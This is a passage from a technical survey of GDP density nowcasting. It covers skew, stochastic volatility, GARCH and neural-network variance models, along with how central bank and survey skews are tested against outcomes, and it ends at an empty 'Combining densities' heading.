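The monthly factors can be linked to GDP in two ways. One is a regression that takes the factors as given and uses them to predict the parameters of GDP's density. The other puts GDP into the same model as the monthly series, which is difficult when the errors follow a skewed t distribution. Quarterly growth is roughly a weighted sum of monthly growth rates, so quarterly locations follow from monthly ones for any distribution. If the errors are normal and independent, the quarterly variance is also the sum of the monthly variances, each multiplied by its squared weight. But a sum of skewed t errors is not a skewed t, and no simple formula gives its scale and shape. Labonne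 avoids this problem by converting the monthly series into quarterly growth rates measured every month, so that GDP and the other series can share the scale and shape factors directly.

Nowcasting also needs an extra filtering step. In an ordinary score-driven model, the prediction errors for May's data change the parameters for June but leave May's as predicted in April. That is enough for forecasting later months, but a nowcast of second-quarter growth also depends on the estimates for May, which should use May's data once they are released. Labonne therefore adds an equation that uses each month's errors to revise that month's own factors, and computes the nowcast from the revised values.

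### Stochastic volatility

A stochastic volatility model gives the scale random shocks of its own. In its simplest form it is

yₜ = mₜ + exp(hₜ/2)εₜ, with hₜ = γ₀ + γ₁hₜ₋₁ + νₜ,

where mₜ is the mean predicted from past data, εₜ is a standard normal shock, hₜ is the log variance and νₜ is a normal shock independent of εₜ. Nobody observes hₜ, so the forecaster has to infer it from the size of recent errors. A large error suggests that the variance has risen, and the rise fades slowly. With γ₁ = 0.9, half of a jump in the log variance is still there six or seven quarters later.

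The sign of an error has no effect on the inferred scale. To form the density for the next quarter, the model averages normal curves with different widths but the same mean. The result has fatter tails than a normal curve and, if the other parameters are known, no skew.

### Skew without a skewed shock

A model of this kind can still generate a strongly skewed history of growth. The usual measure of skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation, which is zero for a symmetric distribution. Suppose quarterly growth is normally distributed with mean 0.8% and standard deviation 0.5 percentage points in 85% of quarters, and with mean −0.5% and standard deviation 1.2 points in the other 15%. Each of these distributions is symmetric, but the skewness of all quarters together is −1.5.

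If m is the overall mean, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance that apply in a given quarter, the average cubed deviation is

E(y − m)³ = E(μ − m)³ + 3 Cov(μ, σ²).

The first term is −0.20 because most quarters have a mean slightly above the average and a few have a mean far below it. The second is −0.59 because the low mean comes with the high variance. Dividing their sum by the cubed standard deviation, 0.52, gives a skewness of −1.5. If the standard deviation were 0.5 in both parts, the skewness would be only −0.6. It would be zero if the two means were equal, even if the variances differed.

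This is unconditional skew, a property of the whole record of growth. Conditional skew is the skew of the density for a single quarter, given the information set. In the example, a forecaster who can tell from the data which kind of quarter it is should publish the normal curve for that kind, which has no skew. Otherwise, the forecaster should publish a mixture of the two curves, weighted by the probability of each kind of quarter. The table shows how that mixture changes as a recession becomes more likely, with growth expressed as a quarterly rate.

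| Chance of the weak part | Mean | Standard deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.74% | 0.62 | −1.3 |
| 15% | 0.61% | 0.80 | −1.5 |
| 50% | 0.15% | 1.13 | −0.8 |
| 90% | −0.37% | 1.21 | −0.1 |

The skew is strongest while a recession is possible but unlikely, and it nearly disappears once a recession is evident. The scale keeps rising throughout. So if conditional skew comes from doubt about whether a recession has begun, it should be stronger in early nowcasts of a turning point than in nowcasts made in the middle of a slump.

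Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2022), in *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, apply the distinction to the findings of Adrian and colleagues. In their example, a normal density has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the first period, then mean −2 and standard deviation 2 in the second. The 95th percentile falls from 1.65 to 1.29, while the 5th percentile falls from −1.65 to −5.29, about ten times as far, even though neither density is skewed. If only the mean had changed, both percentiles would have fallen by 2.

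They then estimated a vector autoregression, which predicts each of several variables from the recent values of all of them. The variables were GDP growth, unemployment, inflation, the federal funds rate and the NFCI, and the model had stochastic volatility and symmetric shocks. In its one-quarter-ahead forecasts, downside risk to growth still varied more than upside risk. The model assumes that shocks to growth and shocks to its volatility are independent, but in the estimates volatility tended to be high when growth was low, with a correlation of −0.26 between volatility and a four-quarter average of growth.

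When bad news lowers the mean and raises the variance of a predictive density for growth, the lower tail moves more than the upper one, whether the density is symmetric or skewed. This popular piece of evidence therefore does not establish that the density is skewed. Carriero and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim that predictive densities for growth are truly symmetric.

GDP growth can also show little skew over the whole record but plenty in individual quarters, because positive skew in expansions can offset negative skew in recessions. Delle Monache and colleagues estimated the unconditional skewness of US GDP growth at −0.42 for 1973–2019 and −2.58 for 1973–2020, but could not reject symmetry in either sample. They did reject a constant shape parameter, even after letting location and scale vary. In a simulation where location and scale moved together but each density was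 symmetric, their model correctly estimated a shape near zero. Their finding of changing skew is therefore not just a result of location and scale moving together, the pattern Carriero and colleagues describe.

### When level and volatility shocks arrive together

Normal shocks can also produce conditional skew if the same surprise affects both the level and the volatility of growth. In a second version of their model, Carriero and colleagues let a common uncertainty factor raise the variance of all five variables and also enter their means. If the factor jumps, growth will have a lower mean and a wider spread. A forecaster does not know the factor's next value, so the forecast averages over its possible values, which gives a mixture like the one in the table.

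This version could produce skewed densities for GDP growth but seldom did. For forecasts one quarter ahead, a test at the 5% level rejected symmetry in 7% of quarters, compared with 8% for the version with symmetric shocks. Four quarters ahead, the rates were 19% for this version and 9% for the symmetric one. The test rejected symmetry in 62% of quarters for the federal funds rate and in at least 90% for the NFCI, so the model could produce asymmetry where the data supported it. However, these tests apply only to the model's own densities, and a different model could detect skew that this one misses.

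Caldara, Mumtaz and Zhong (2026), in *Risk in a Data-Rich Model*, apply the same idea to a dynamic factor model of 116 monthly US series. A shock to a factor's level is correlated with the shock to its volatility, past volatility affects the factors, and past factors affect volatility. These links create skew that builds up over time. Suppose the first month's shock is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the second month's is normal with standard deviation 1 after a good first month and 2 after a bad one. Both shocks are symmetric, but their sum has a skewness of −0.7 because outcomes spread out more after a bad first month. A model like this can therefore give quarterly growth a long left tail even if no monthly shock is skewed.

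Each series inherits some of this through its loadings. Caldara and colleagues find that the loadings explain 55% of the differences in tail asymmetry between series, and that the loadings on the financial and inflation factors matter most. They call tail risk asymmetric when one tail varies more over time than the other, so a series can have asymmetric risk even if its density is symmetric in every period.

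### Giving skew a process of its own

Other models make the shocks themselves skewed and let the amount of skew drift. Renzetti (2021), in *Modelling and Forecasting Macroeconomic Risk with Time Varying Skewness Stochastic Volatility Models*, replaces the normal shock εₜ with one from a skew-normal distribution, whose shape parameter λₜ follows

λₜ = φλₜ₋₁ + ξₜ,

with ξₜ a normal shock. The log variance has its own separate equation. A skew-normal shock can be written as

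ε = ζ + ω(δ|v| + √(1 − δ²) z), with δ = λ/√(1 + λ²),

where v and z are independent standard normal variables. The term with |v| always pushes in the same direction, and that creates the skew. It would also shift the mean and change the variance, so Renzetti sets ζ = −ωδ√(2/π) and ω² = 1/(1 − 2δ²/π), which keep the mean at 0 and the variance at 1. With λ = −3, the shock has a skewness of −0.67 and the same mean and variance as a standard normal one. In this model, a change in λ alters only the shape of the density, and indicators such as financial conditions can enter the equation for λ directly. A skew-normal shock cannot have a skewness beyond about ±1, less than the −1.5 in the mixture example, but Renzetti also offers a version with skewed t shocks.

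Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar (2025), in *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness*, let volatility and skew respond to past economic data and affect the economy in turn. Each shock is d|v| + e, where e is normal with changing variance and d is the skew term. They do not centre d|v|, so a d of −1 lowers the shock's mean by 0.8. It also adds 0.36 to the variance. In US data from 1875 to 2023, the skew of output shocks was mostly close to zero. It turned negative in the Great Depression, the mid-1950s, the early 1980s and the financial crisis of 2007–09, but the estimates for those episodes were imprecise.

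Delle Monache and colleagues, by contrast, found pronounced negative skew in recessions and positive skew in expansions. Their sample is much shorter, and the two models also split a recession's fall in growth differently between location and skew. Ferreira and colleagues measure the skew of what remains after past output, inflation, credit spreads, volatility and skew have shifted the mean. In Delle Monache and colleagues' score-driven model, the location hardly moves, so the shape parameter has to account for most of the fall in mean growth as well as any lengthening of the left tail.

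## Does a skewed density say which way the nowcast will err?

When a density nowcast is skewed, growth has a different chance of falling below its mode, median and mean. Németh and Hadházi interpret a long left tail in critical periods as a warning that growth will come in below the nowcast, but whether that is right depends on which of the three the forecaster publishes as the point nowcast.

### One density, three point nowcasts

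If a two-piece normal density for annualised growth has its mode at 0, a left-hand spread a of 2 percentage points and a right-hand spread b of 1, the chance of an outcome below the mode is a/(a + b) = 2/3. This is because the two halves have the same height at the mode, so their areas are proportional to their spreads.

The average of half a normal curve with spread a lies a√(2/π) from its peak. Weighting the two halves by their areas gives

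mean = √(2/π) × (b² − a²)/(a + b) = √(2/π) × (b − a) = −0.80.

Below the mode, the distribution function is F(x) = 2a/(a + b) × Φ(x/a), here (4/3)Φ(x/2). The median solves F(x) = 1/2, so Φ(x/2) = 3/8 and x = −0.64. The probability of an outcome below the mean is F(−0.80) = (4/3)Φ(−0.40) = 0.46.

| Point nowcast | Value | Chance of growth below it | Average error when below | Average error when above | Average error overall |
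|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0.00 | 67% | −1.60 | +0.80 | −0.80 |
| Median | −0.64 | 50% | −1.39 | +1.06 | −0.16 |
| Mean | −0.80 | 46% | −1.34 | +1.14 | 0.00 |

If the density is negatively skewed and the point nowcast is its mode, a negative error is more likely than a positive one. If the nowcast is the median, the two are equally likely, although negative errors are larger on average. If it is the mean, a positive error is slightly more likely.

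Negative skew implies that misses below the mean are rarer but larger than misses above it. In this example, growth is more than 3 points below the mean 3.8% of the time and more than 3 points above it 0.9% of the time. Misses smaller than about 1.4 points are more often above the mean.

### Why skew cannot predict the average error around the mean

The zero in the last row doesn't depend on the two-piece normal. If a density is correct given the forecaster's information, its mean μ is the expected value of growth given that information. The forecaster computes the skew from the same information, so the error y − μ averages zero whether the skew is negative, positive or zero.

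The chance of a negative error is below one half only if the mean is below the median. Negative skew makes that likely but does not guarantee it. Suppose an outcome is −4 with probability 5%, −0.5 with probability 50% and +1 with probability 45%. The mean is zero and the skewness is −1.7, yet the outcome falls below the mean 55% of the time.

Németh and Hadházi use the mean of each density as their nowcast, so if the densities are right, the expected error is zero in every quarter, whatever the skew. They illustrate their claim that skew signals the direction of the error with 2020, when one of their methods produced negative skew for the second quarter and positive skew for the third, but two quarters are too few to show what happens on average.

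Suppose a longer record showed that growth is on average 0.4 points below the density's mean when the density has a long left tail. That would be a flaw in the density, because its mean would not reflect information already in the model. The forecaster should then lower the mean by 0.4 points in such quarters, after which the skew would no longer predict the error.

### Whose errors skew can predict

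The claim is much stronger when the point nowcast comes from someone who ignored the skew. The clearest case is a modal projection. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld (2011) surveyed the practice of central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in *How informative are central bank assessments of macroeconomic risks?* and found that almost all published the mode as their central forecast. These institutions described an upward or downward "balance of risks" around it, meaning that the outcome was more likely to be on that side. In 2010, for example, Portugal's central bank put a 63% chance on annual GDP growth in 2011 falling below its projection. With a two-piece normal, that requires a left-hand spread 1.7 times the right-hand one.

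Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld collect reasons for publishing such skews, which show how a skew could carry information. Oil prices may jump after the staff have fixed the central forecast, when there is time to adjust only the shape of the density. The forecast may rest on a conventional assumption that the forecasters do not believe, such as a constant exchange rate. A minority on the policy committee may disagree with the central number. In all these cases, the skew reflects information that the published central forecast leaves out, and a reader can recover it by using the mean of the density instead of the mode.

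Skew can also accompany the errors of a rival model with symmetric densities. If the skewed density is right and has mean μ, while the rival's is centred on c, the rival's error averages μ − c. In the example above, a rival centred on 0 would have an average error of −0.80. A rival centred on −0.80 would have an average error of zero despite ignoring the skew, but its probabilities for particular outcomes would still be wrong, especially in the tails.

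This suggests regressing the rival's errors on both the difference in means, μ − c, and the skew. If the skewed density is right, the coefficient on μ − c is 1 and the coefficient on the skew is 0, since the difference in means contains all the information about the average error. Skew on its own predicts the rival's error only because it tends to move with that difference.

### How to test a stated skew

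Central banks publish both the mode and the skew, so an evaluator can check them against outcomes. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld (2011), in *Evaluating macroeconomic risk forecasts*, measure skew by the gap between mean and mode divided by the standard deviation, which statisticians call Pearson mode skewness. In the example it is −0.52, about as large as any skew in the central bank forecasts they studied. With m for the mode and σ for the stated standard deviation, the regression is

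(y − m)/σ = α + β(μ − m)/σ + ε.

If the stated skews are right, α is 0 and β is 1. If they contain no information, β is 0. A constant bias in the mode affects α but not β. Overstating the standard deviation pulls the estimate of β towards zero.

Subtracting the skew term from both sides turns this into a regression for errors around the mean:

(y − μ)/σ = α + (β − 1)(μ − m)/σ + ε.

The slope is therefore 1 for errors around the mode and 0 for errors around the mean if the skews are correct, and 0 and −1 if they are uninformative. A forecaster who states a negative skew without good reason also lowers the mean without good reason, so if the mean is the point nowcast, growth comes in above it on average and the errors are positive.

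Some central banks publish only the direction of the risk. An evaluator can then test whether outcomes exceed the central forecast more often after a stated upward risk than after a downward one, but this discards the information in the size of the skew. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld simulated forecasts whose skews were all correct and spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The difference in frequency was only 16 percentage points, so the outcome was on the stated side about 58% of the time. With 30 forecasts, the test was significant in 13% of samples using directions alone and in 32% using the size of the skew. With 200 forecasts, the test using sizes was significant in 98% of samples.

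The usual skewness measure cubes deviations, so a few large errors dominate it. As a result, with 20 forecasts, a test based on this measure at the 5% level rejected about 15% of the time, whatever the true skew.

Another approach is to remove the skew and compare scores, but the result depends on what the evaluator holds fixed. If the two-piece normal in the example is the true distribution, replacing it with a normal density with the same mean and standard deviation lowers the expected log score by 0.025. If the normal density has the same standard deviation but is centred on the mode, the expected score falls by 0.16. More than four-fifths of this larger loss comes from moving the mean, so an evaluator who centred the normal on the mode would mistakenly attribute most of that difference to the density's shape.

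The ordinary test of whether a mean forecast is unbiased and efficient does not reliably show whether the skew is informative, because skew can have very little effect on the mean. In the Bank of England's inflation nowcasts, the variance of the mode was more than 200 times the variance of the gap between mean and mode. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld calculate that even if those gaps had been pure noise, the Bank's mean would have had a correlation of 0.9975 with the best possible one.

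### Inflation: what central banks' stated skews were worth

The most direct tests concern inflation, not growth. In their paper on central banks, Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld apply the regression to the Bank of England's inflation forecasts from 1998:Q1 to 2010:Q2, for horizons from the current quarter to eight quarters ahead. Of the 50 nowcasts, 24 had a skewed density. For the nowcasts, the estimate of β was −0.45 (standard error 0.61), which is compatible with skews that carry no information but not with correct skews, which require a value of 1.

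The data rejected a β of 1 at every horizon except eight quarters, where the estimate was 0.71. That estimate was not robust: it changed to −0.46 when the eight-quarter regression was estimated separately instead of jointly with the others. The direction of risk the Bank stated was no better at predicting which way the forecast would err. In the nowcasts, inflation came in above the mode 57% of the time after a stated downward risk and 47% of the time after an upward one. Three quarters ahead, inflation was above the central forecast every time the Bank had stated a downward risk.

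The sample for Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, was too small to show whether skew predicted the direction of the errors. It contained 27 nowcasts from 1999 to 2006, 13 of them skewed, and the estimate of β was 1.08 with a standard error of 1.68. At the longest horizon, dropping a single observation changed the estimate from 0.27 to −1.06.

One objection is that a central bank may act on its own warning. If it reports an upward risk to inflation and then raises interest rates, inflation may stay low even though the warning was justified. But policy works with a delay, so this should hardly affect nowcasts, and the estimates of β should fall as the horizon lengthens. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld found no such decline.

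The regression covers more than twelve years and finds no reliable connection between the Bank of England's stated skews and its errors. The published version of the study, *How Informative Are Central Bank Assessments of Macroeconomic Risks?* (2012), likewise reports no significant evidence of a connection for either bank at any horizon from zero to eight quarters. A better defence of the Bank is that it was guarding against rare events, though this explains a few years without a connection more easily than twelve. In the late 1990s the Bank saw a risk that sterling would fall sharply and push up inflation. By mid-2000 this had not happened, and the Bank noted that its modal forecasts had generally been closer to the outcomes than its means. An event with a 20% chance of happening usually does not happen, so its absence over a few years is only weak evidence that the Bank misjudged the risk.

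### Growth: central banks and judgment

The Bank of England also published skewed densities for GDP growth, but Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld left them out because data revisions make the forecast errors harder to interpret. They warn that growth may differ from inflation. If the economy switches between distinct states of expansion and recession, a forecaster can give useful skews, at least for short horizons.

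Suppose quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points around a mean of 0.8% in expansions and −0.5% in recessions. If a forecaster is 80% sure that the economy is in an expansion, the density has a mode of 0.79% and a mean of 0.54%, so growth falls below the mode by an average of 0.25 points. If the forecaster is instead 80% sure of a recession, the mode is −0.49% and the mean is −0.24%, so growth exceeds the mode by an average of 0.25 points. The risks are therefore on the downside in an expansion and on the upside in a recession. Delle Monache and colleagues estimated the opposite pattern, with negative skew in recessions, so the sign of a useful skew depends on the model of growth.

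The evidence on judgmental skews for growth is mostly unfavourable. In *Does judgment improve macroeconomic density forecasts?*, Galvão, Garratt and Mitchell (2021) tested judgments about the mean, variance and skew of UK output growth and inflation. They defined judgment as the difference between professional forecasters' densities and those of statistical models. They used entropic tilting, which changes a model's density as little as possible while making it match a chosen feature of another density, such as its mean. They could therefore give the model the forecasters' view of one feature at a time, and avoid crediting skew with gains that came from a better location.

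Galvão and colleagues found that judgments about the mean tended to improve the densities at short horizons and in times of high uncertainty, while judgments about skew generally made them less accurate. The one exception was growth at longer horizons after the Great Recession, when the statistical models were slow to adjust to lower downside risks. Forecasters' skews were therefore informative in that episode, but about falling downside risk and at horizons too long for a nowcast.

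Published densities can also understate the risk of bad outcomes. *When Growth-at-Risk Hits the Fan* compares GDP fan charts with statistical models of growth-at-risk and finds that the models are better in the left tail, especially at medium-term horizons, but generally worse at the centre. Combining the two gave the best densities. The fan charts' left tails could therefore be improved, but the comparison doesn't show whether the fault was in their skew or their scale.

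### Growth: what survey densities add

In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey now run by the Philadelphia Fed, respondents give a point forecast of annual GDP growth and a histogram of probabilities for different ranges of growth. It is unclear from the survey whether the point forecast is a mean, median or mode. In *Inconsistent survey histograms and point forecasts revisited*, Clements (2025) used surveys from 1981 to 2019 to check which of the three it could be.

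A histogram doesn't show how probability is spread within each range, so it doesn't determine an exact mean. If a respondent puts 50% on growth of 2–3%, 30% on 3–4% and 20% on 4–5%, the mean could be anywhere from 2.7% to 3.7%. Clements therefore counted a point forecast as inconsistent only if it fell outside the range of possible means.

In first-quarter surveys, 77% of the point forecasts for the following calendar year were consistent with the histogram's mean and 87% with its mode. The point forecast was above every mean the histogram allowed in 18% of cases and below every one in 5%. In fourth-quarter surveys, about 92% of the point forecasts for the current year were consistent with each of the three measures (mean, median and mode).

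The long-horizon pattern would arise if forecasters reported the mode of a negatively skewed density. The histogram means should then have a smaller mean squared error than the point forecasts. Clements compared median squared errors instead, and the point forecasts did better at seven of eight horizons. In fourth-quarter surveys, the median squared error was 0.010 for the point forecasts and 0.032 for the histogram means.

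When growth is skewed, a mode can have a lower median squared error than a mean, but in the two-piece normal above the advantage is only 3%. That is too small to explain a threefold gap, though it could account for part of the 8% gap at the longest horizon. Clements concludes that the inconsistencies mainly reflect poor histograms. His earlier work did not support the idea that forecasters shift their point forecasts because they dislike errors in one direction more than the other.

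Slow updating of histograms can also create a false appearance of skew. When forecasters raised their point forecast of current-year growth by one percentage point, the gap between that forecast and their histogram mean widened by about 0.25 points on average. After bad news, the histogram mean would therefore tend to end up above the point forecast. An analyst who treated the point forecast as a mode would then mistake an outdated histogram for an upward risk to growth.

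Averaging densities across respondents is another source of spurious skew. Suppose nine forecasters have normal densities for annual growth centred on 2%, a tenth forecaster has one centred on −2%, and all ten densities have standard deviations of 1 point. The average density has a skewness of −1.2, although no individual density is skewed. If the pessimist skips the next survey, the skew disappears even if there is no news about the economy. In *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026) find that changes in who responds to the European Central Bank's survey of inflation forecasts distort the spread and tail risks of the combined density.

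An individual's skew is no easier to measure. In *Learning from Survey Density Forecasts*, Almuzara, Crump and colleagues (2026) use consumers' inflation forecasts to show that quite different densities can fit the same histogram exactly. For one respondent, a mild smoothness condition implied a mean between 2.13% and 2.39%, but the standard fitted curve had a mean of 2.42%. Skew measured as the gap between mean and mode is therefore uncertain too.

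Clements (2018), in *Are macroeconomic density forecasts informative?*, found that even the complete survey densities, in aggregate, were no better for growth or inflation than unconditional densities, which assume that uncertainty will be at its past average. This was true even at the shortest horizons, where knowledge of current conditions should help most. The survey's point forecasts are more useful. Schick (2024), in *Real-time Nowcasting Growth-at-Risk using the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, built densities for current-quarter US growth around the median point forecast. This made them more accurate, but allowing for skew and fat tails did not.

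## Does a changing scale improve density nowcasts?

The cleanest test of a changing scale compares two models with symmetric densities that differ only in whether the scale changes. For GDP growth, the model with the changing scale usually does better. In the most detailed US comparison, however, the gain comes from narrower densities in calm decades, and there is no sign of a gain during the financial crisis and the recovery that followed.

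### Real-time nowcasts for the United States

Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2015), in *Realtime nowcasting with a Bayesian mixed frequency model with stochastic volatility*, produced nowcasts of annualised US GDP growth for 1985:Q1 to 2011:Q3, using the data available at the time. They took the second available GDP estimate as the outcome. Each nowcast comes from a regression of GDP growth on its last known value and the monthly figures already published for the quarter on five or twelve indicators. They made four nowcasts per quarter, the first a week into the quarter and the last a week after it ended. One version of each model has normal errors with constant variance, and the other has stochastic volatility, with a log variance that follows a random walk. They also estimated both versions of an autoregression, which predicts growth only from its own past.

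The table shows how much stochastic volatility added to each model's average log score (higher is better). The last two columns are calculated from the averages for the two samples, which contain 107 and 94 quarters.

| Model | First nowcast, 1985–2011 | Last nowcast, 1985–2011 | First nowcast, to 2008:Q2 | Last nowcast, to 2008:Q2 | First nowcast, from 2008:Q3 | Last nowcast, from 2008:Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
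| Autoregression | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.20 | −0.01 |
| Five indicators | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 | −0.41 | 0.04 |
| Twelve indicators | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

For the autoregression, the gain is significant in both samples (p below 0.001). Carriero and colleagues test the other models only against the autoregression with stochastic volatility. In the last nowcast of the quarter, the five-indicator model with stochastic volatility beat that benchmark by 0.28 (p below 0.001), while the constant-variance version beat it by 0.05 (p = 0.49).

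Stochastic volatility had little effect on the point nowcasts, which are the means of the densities. For a given set of indicators, it changed their root mean squared error by no more than 3%. The improvement in log score therefore comes almost entirely from the scale.

### Narrower densities in calm decades

The constant-variance densities were much too wide. Their 70% intervals contained growth 87% to 94% of the time when the models used all past data. With stochastic volatility, coverage was between 63% and 76% and never differed significantly from 70%.

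The excess width comes from estimating the models on data that begin in 1970. US growth became much steadier in the mid-1980s, a change known as the Great Moderation. Suppose errors were twice as large from 1970 to 1984 as in the following ten years. A constant-variance model estimated on all 25 years would then have a standard deviation about 1.7 times too large for the last ten.

A rough calculation shows that this fault alone could account for the gain. If errors are normal and the stated standard deviation is r times the true one, the expected loss of log score is

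ln r − ½(1 − 1/r²).

The autoregression's 70% interval covered 94.4% of outcomes in every nowcast except the first, which implies an r of about 1.84 and a loss of 0.26. Stochastic volatility improved the score by 0.26 to 0.27 in those nowcasts. Correcting the average width would have been enough to produce this gain, even without any ability to anticipate recessions.

A simpler way to handle a slow decline in volatility is to estimate the constant-variance model on a rolling window, which drops the oldest quarter whenever it adds a new one. In the sample that ends in mid-2008, this recovered between 14% and 45% of the gain from stochastic volatility, depending on the model and the date of the nowcast. Rolling windows also made the point nowcasts less accurate, so the comparison probably understates how much of the gain came from narrowing densities that older data had made too wide.

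From 2008:Q3 onwards, the average gain disappears. Densities that had been too wide for two decades were better suited to the collapse in growth at the end of 2008, when narrower densities scored poorly. The evidence for this period is weak, because only four of its thirteen quarters were in the recession. Carriero and colleagues also computed log scores from 5,000 draws using kernel estimates, which are least reliable for extreme outcomes. Still, the gain in their full sample did not come from the crisis.

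Monthly data can also reduce the need for a changing scale. As more figures came out during the quarter, the gain in the twelve-indicator model fell from 0.27 to 0.13, and its estimated volatility varied less over time. Some of the large errors that appear as high volatility in an autoregression come from movements in growth that employment or production figures could have predicted. However, the gain did not fall in this way in the five-indicator model.

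### Six countries and the case for fat tails

A fat-tailed t distribution with a constant scale can also produce a few very large errors, so such errors do not prove that the scale changes. With fat tails alone, an extreme outcome is equally likely every quarter, whereas a changing scale makes it more likely in some quarters than in others.

*Performance analysis of nowcasting of GDP growth when allowing for conditional heteroscedasticity* separates the two for Australia, Canada, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It combines an autoregression for quarterly growth with either a constant or a changing variance, and with either normal or t-distributed errors. The changing variance follows a GARCH model, a standard tool in finance:

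σₜ² = ω + αεₜ₋₁² + βσₜ₋₁²,

where εₜ₋₁ is the previous quarter's error. The nowcasts cover 1994:Q4 to 2019:Q3 and use revised data.

With a constant variance, the estimated t distributions had very fat tails, with two to seven degrees of freedom. Once the variance could change, only the UK and US data still supported fat tails. Most of the apparent fat tails therefore came from mixing calm and volatile periods.

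GARCH brought the PITs closer to uniform in every country except France, and replacing normal errors with t errors made little further difference. For Australia and the UK, formal tests rejected uniform PITs under a constant variance but not under GARCH. For Japan and the US, the tests rejected uniformity under all four models. Because the comparison uses PITs, it measures calibration but not the size of the gain in log score or CRPS. Point nowcasts barely changed.

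Australia is informative because its growth did not move much in 2008. Its estimated α + β, which determines how long a change in variance lasts, was 0.99, so half of any deviation from the long-run variance would remain after 17 years. This is consistent with the slow downward trend in volatility in the data. For the other countries with evidence of GARCH, α + β was roughly between 0.6 and 0.9, which gives half-lives of one to seven quarters. The same equation can therefore represent both a long decline in volatility and bursts that last about as long as a recession.

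### A scale that rises after the error

In a GARCH model, the first large error of a recession cannot widen the density for the quarter in which it occurs. The next table shows a hypothetical recession and recovery with α = 0.3, β = 0.5 and a long-run standard deviation of 0.5 quarterly percentage points. The last column compares the GARCH density's log score with that of a normal density whose standard deviation is always 0.5.

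| Quarter | Error | Stated standard deviation | Gain in log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 1.17 | +0.78 |
| 3 | +0.2 | 1.02 | −0.65 |
| 4 | +0.2 | 0.76 | −0.38 |
| 5 | +0.2 | 0.59 | −0.15 |

In the first quarter, growth misses the nowcast by four standard deviations, and the changing scale doesn't help. It helps in the second quarter but then keeps the density too wide during the recovery. Over the whole episode, the changing scale loses about 0.4. If the second error were −1.5 instead of −1.0, it would gain 1.3. A scale that reacts to past errors therefore produces a net gain when large errors follow one another, and short recessions have few quarters in which that can happen.

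Stochastic volatility estimated only from GDP errors also adjusts with a delay. The delay is even longer for a nowcast made in the first month of a quarter, because the latest known error is two quarters old.

Charts of estimated volatility can make a model seem to have responded to a recession earlier than it did. Carriero and colleagues plot volatility estimates based on the whole sample, and these rise during the Great Recession. But an estimate for early 2008 that uses data up to 2011 already reflects the later collapse. Volatility changes gradually in the model, so a large error raises the estimates for the quarters both before and after it. Only the densities issued at the time can show whether the model gave a warning.

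Monthly series can shorten the delay because large monthly surprises can widen the density for GDP before the GDP error is known. This can happen in Labonne's model and in that of Marcellino, Porqueddu and Venditti (2013), *Short-term GDP forecasting with a mixed frequency dynamic factor model*, where volatility changes both in the common factor and in the shocks specific to each series. The published version, *Short-term GDP forecasting with a mixed-frequency dynamic factor model with stochastic volatility* (2016), reports that stochastic volatility improved both point and density forecasts for the euro area. In the US and six-country results, by contrast, point nowcasts hardly changed.

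### Learning the scale from indicators

To give a warning before any large error has occurred, the scale has to depend on something other than errors. Goulet Coulombe, Frenette and Klieber (2023), in *From Reactive to Proactive Volatility Modeling with Hemisphere Neural Networks*, built a neural network with one branch for the mean of growth and another for its variance. Both branches use the same large set of quarterly US series and share their first layers. Training minimises

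Σ [(yₜ₊₁ − mₜ)²/vₜ + ln vₜ],

where mₜ and vₜ are the predicted mean and variance. Apart from constants, this is the negative log score of a normal density. A higher vₜ reduces the penalty for a large error, but the second term makes that costly in quarters when the error turns out to be small. The network therefore benefits from raising the variance only when the indicators resemble those that preceded large errors in the past.

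Overfitting is a particular danger here because a large network can reproduce its training data almost exactly, leaving errors close to zero and making its forecasts far too certain. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues fix the average variance during training at a level based on errors for blocks of quarters that the network did not train on. After training, they use such errors again to recalibrate the variance.

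They forecast US growth one quarter ahead, so their model has less information than a nowcast that uses monthly data for the current quarter. The next table compares their network with three models whose scale reacts to past errors. The fit to error size is an R² measuring how well the predicted volatility matches the absolute errors, and a negative value means the predicted volatility fits worse than a constant.

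| Model | Relative root mean squared error, 2007–2019 | Log score, 2007–2019 (higher is better) | Fit to error size, 2007–2019 | Fit to error size, 2007–2022 without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with a variance branch | 0.83 | 3.93 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Standard network, stochastic volatility | 0.93 | 3.82 | 0.18 | −1.57 |
| Standard network, GARCH | 0.93 | 3.80 | 0.21 | −3.82 |
| Autoregression, stochastic volatility | 1.01 | 3.75 | −0.23 | −0.68 |

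The variance branch has better log scores, but its mean forecasts were also more accurate. If two normal densities are each scaled correctly for their own errors, the expected difference in log score is the logarithm of the ratio of their error sizes. For the first two rows, this is ln(0.93/0.83) = 0.11, the same as the actual difference. The better log score could therefore come entirely from the more accurate mean forecasts.

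The fit to error size is more direct evidence about the scale, and the network leads on it too. Its advantage before 2020 is modest and rests on 52 quarters with one recession. The advantage is much larger in the longer sample, although that sample leaves out 2020. This is probably because the reactive models' densities were still very wide in 2021, after the extreme errors of the year before. At a horizon of four quarters, the advantage over stochastic volatility disappears in the longer sample, where the fit is 0.06 for the variance branch and 0.07 for the standard network with stochastic volatility.

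*Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) examines how reliable such gains are by treating each improvement over a benchmark like an investment return. One measure, the Sortino ratio, divides the average gain by the typical size of the losses. Across several economic variables and horizons, the network with a variance branch had larger and steadier log-score gains than its competitors, with fewer severe failures. This supports the method in general, but the results are pooled over variables such as inflation and unemployment, so they are weak evidence about the scale of GDP densities in recessions. Goulet Coulombe is also one of the network's developers.

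### Combining densities

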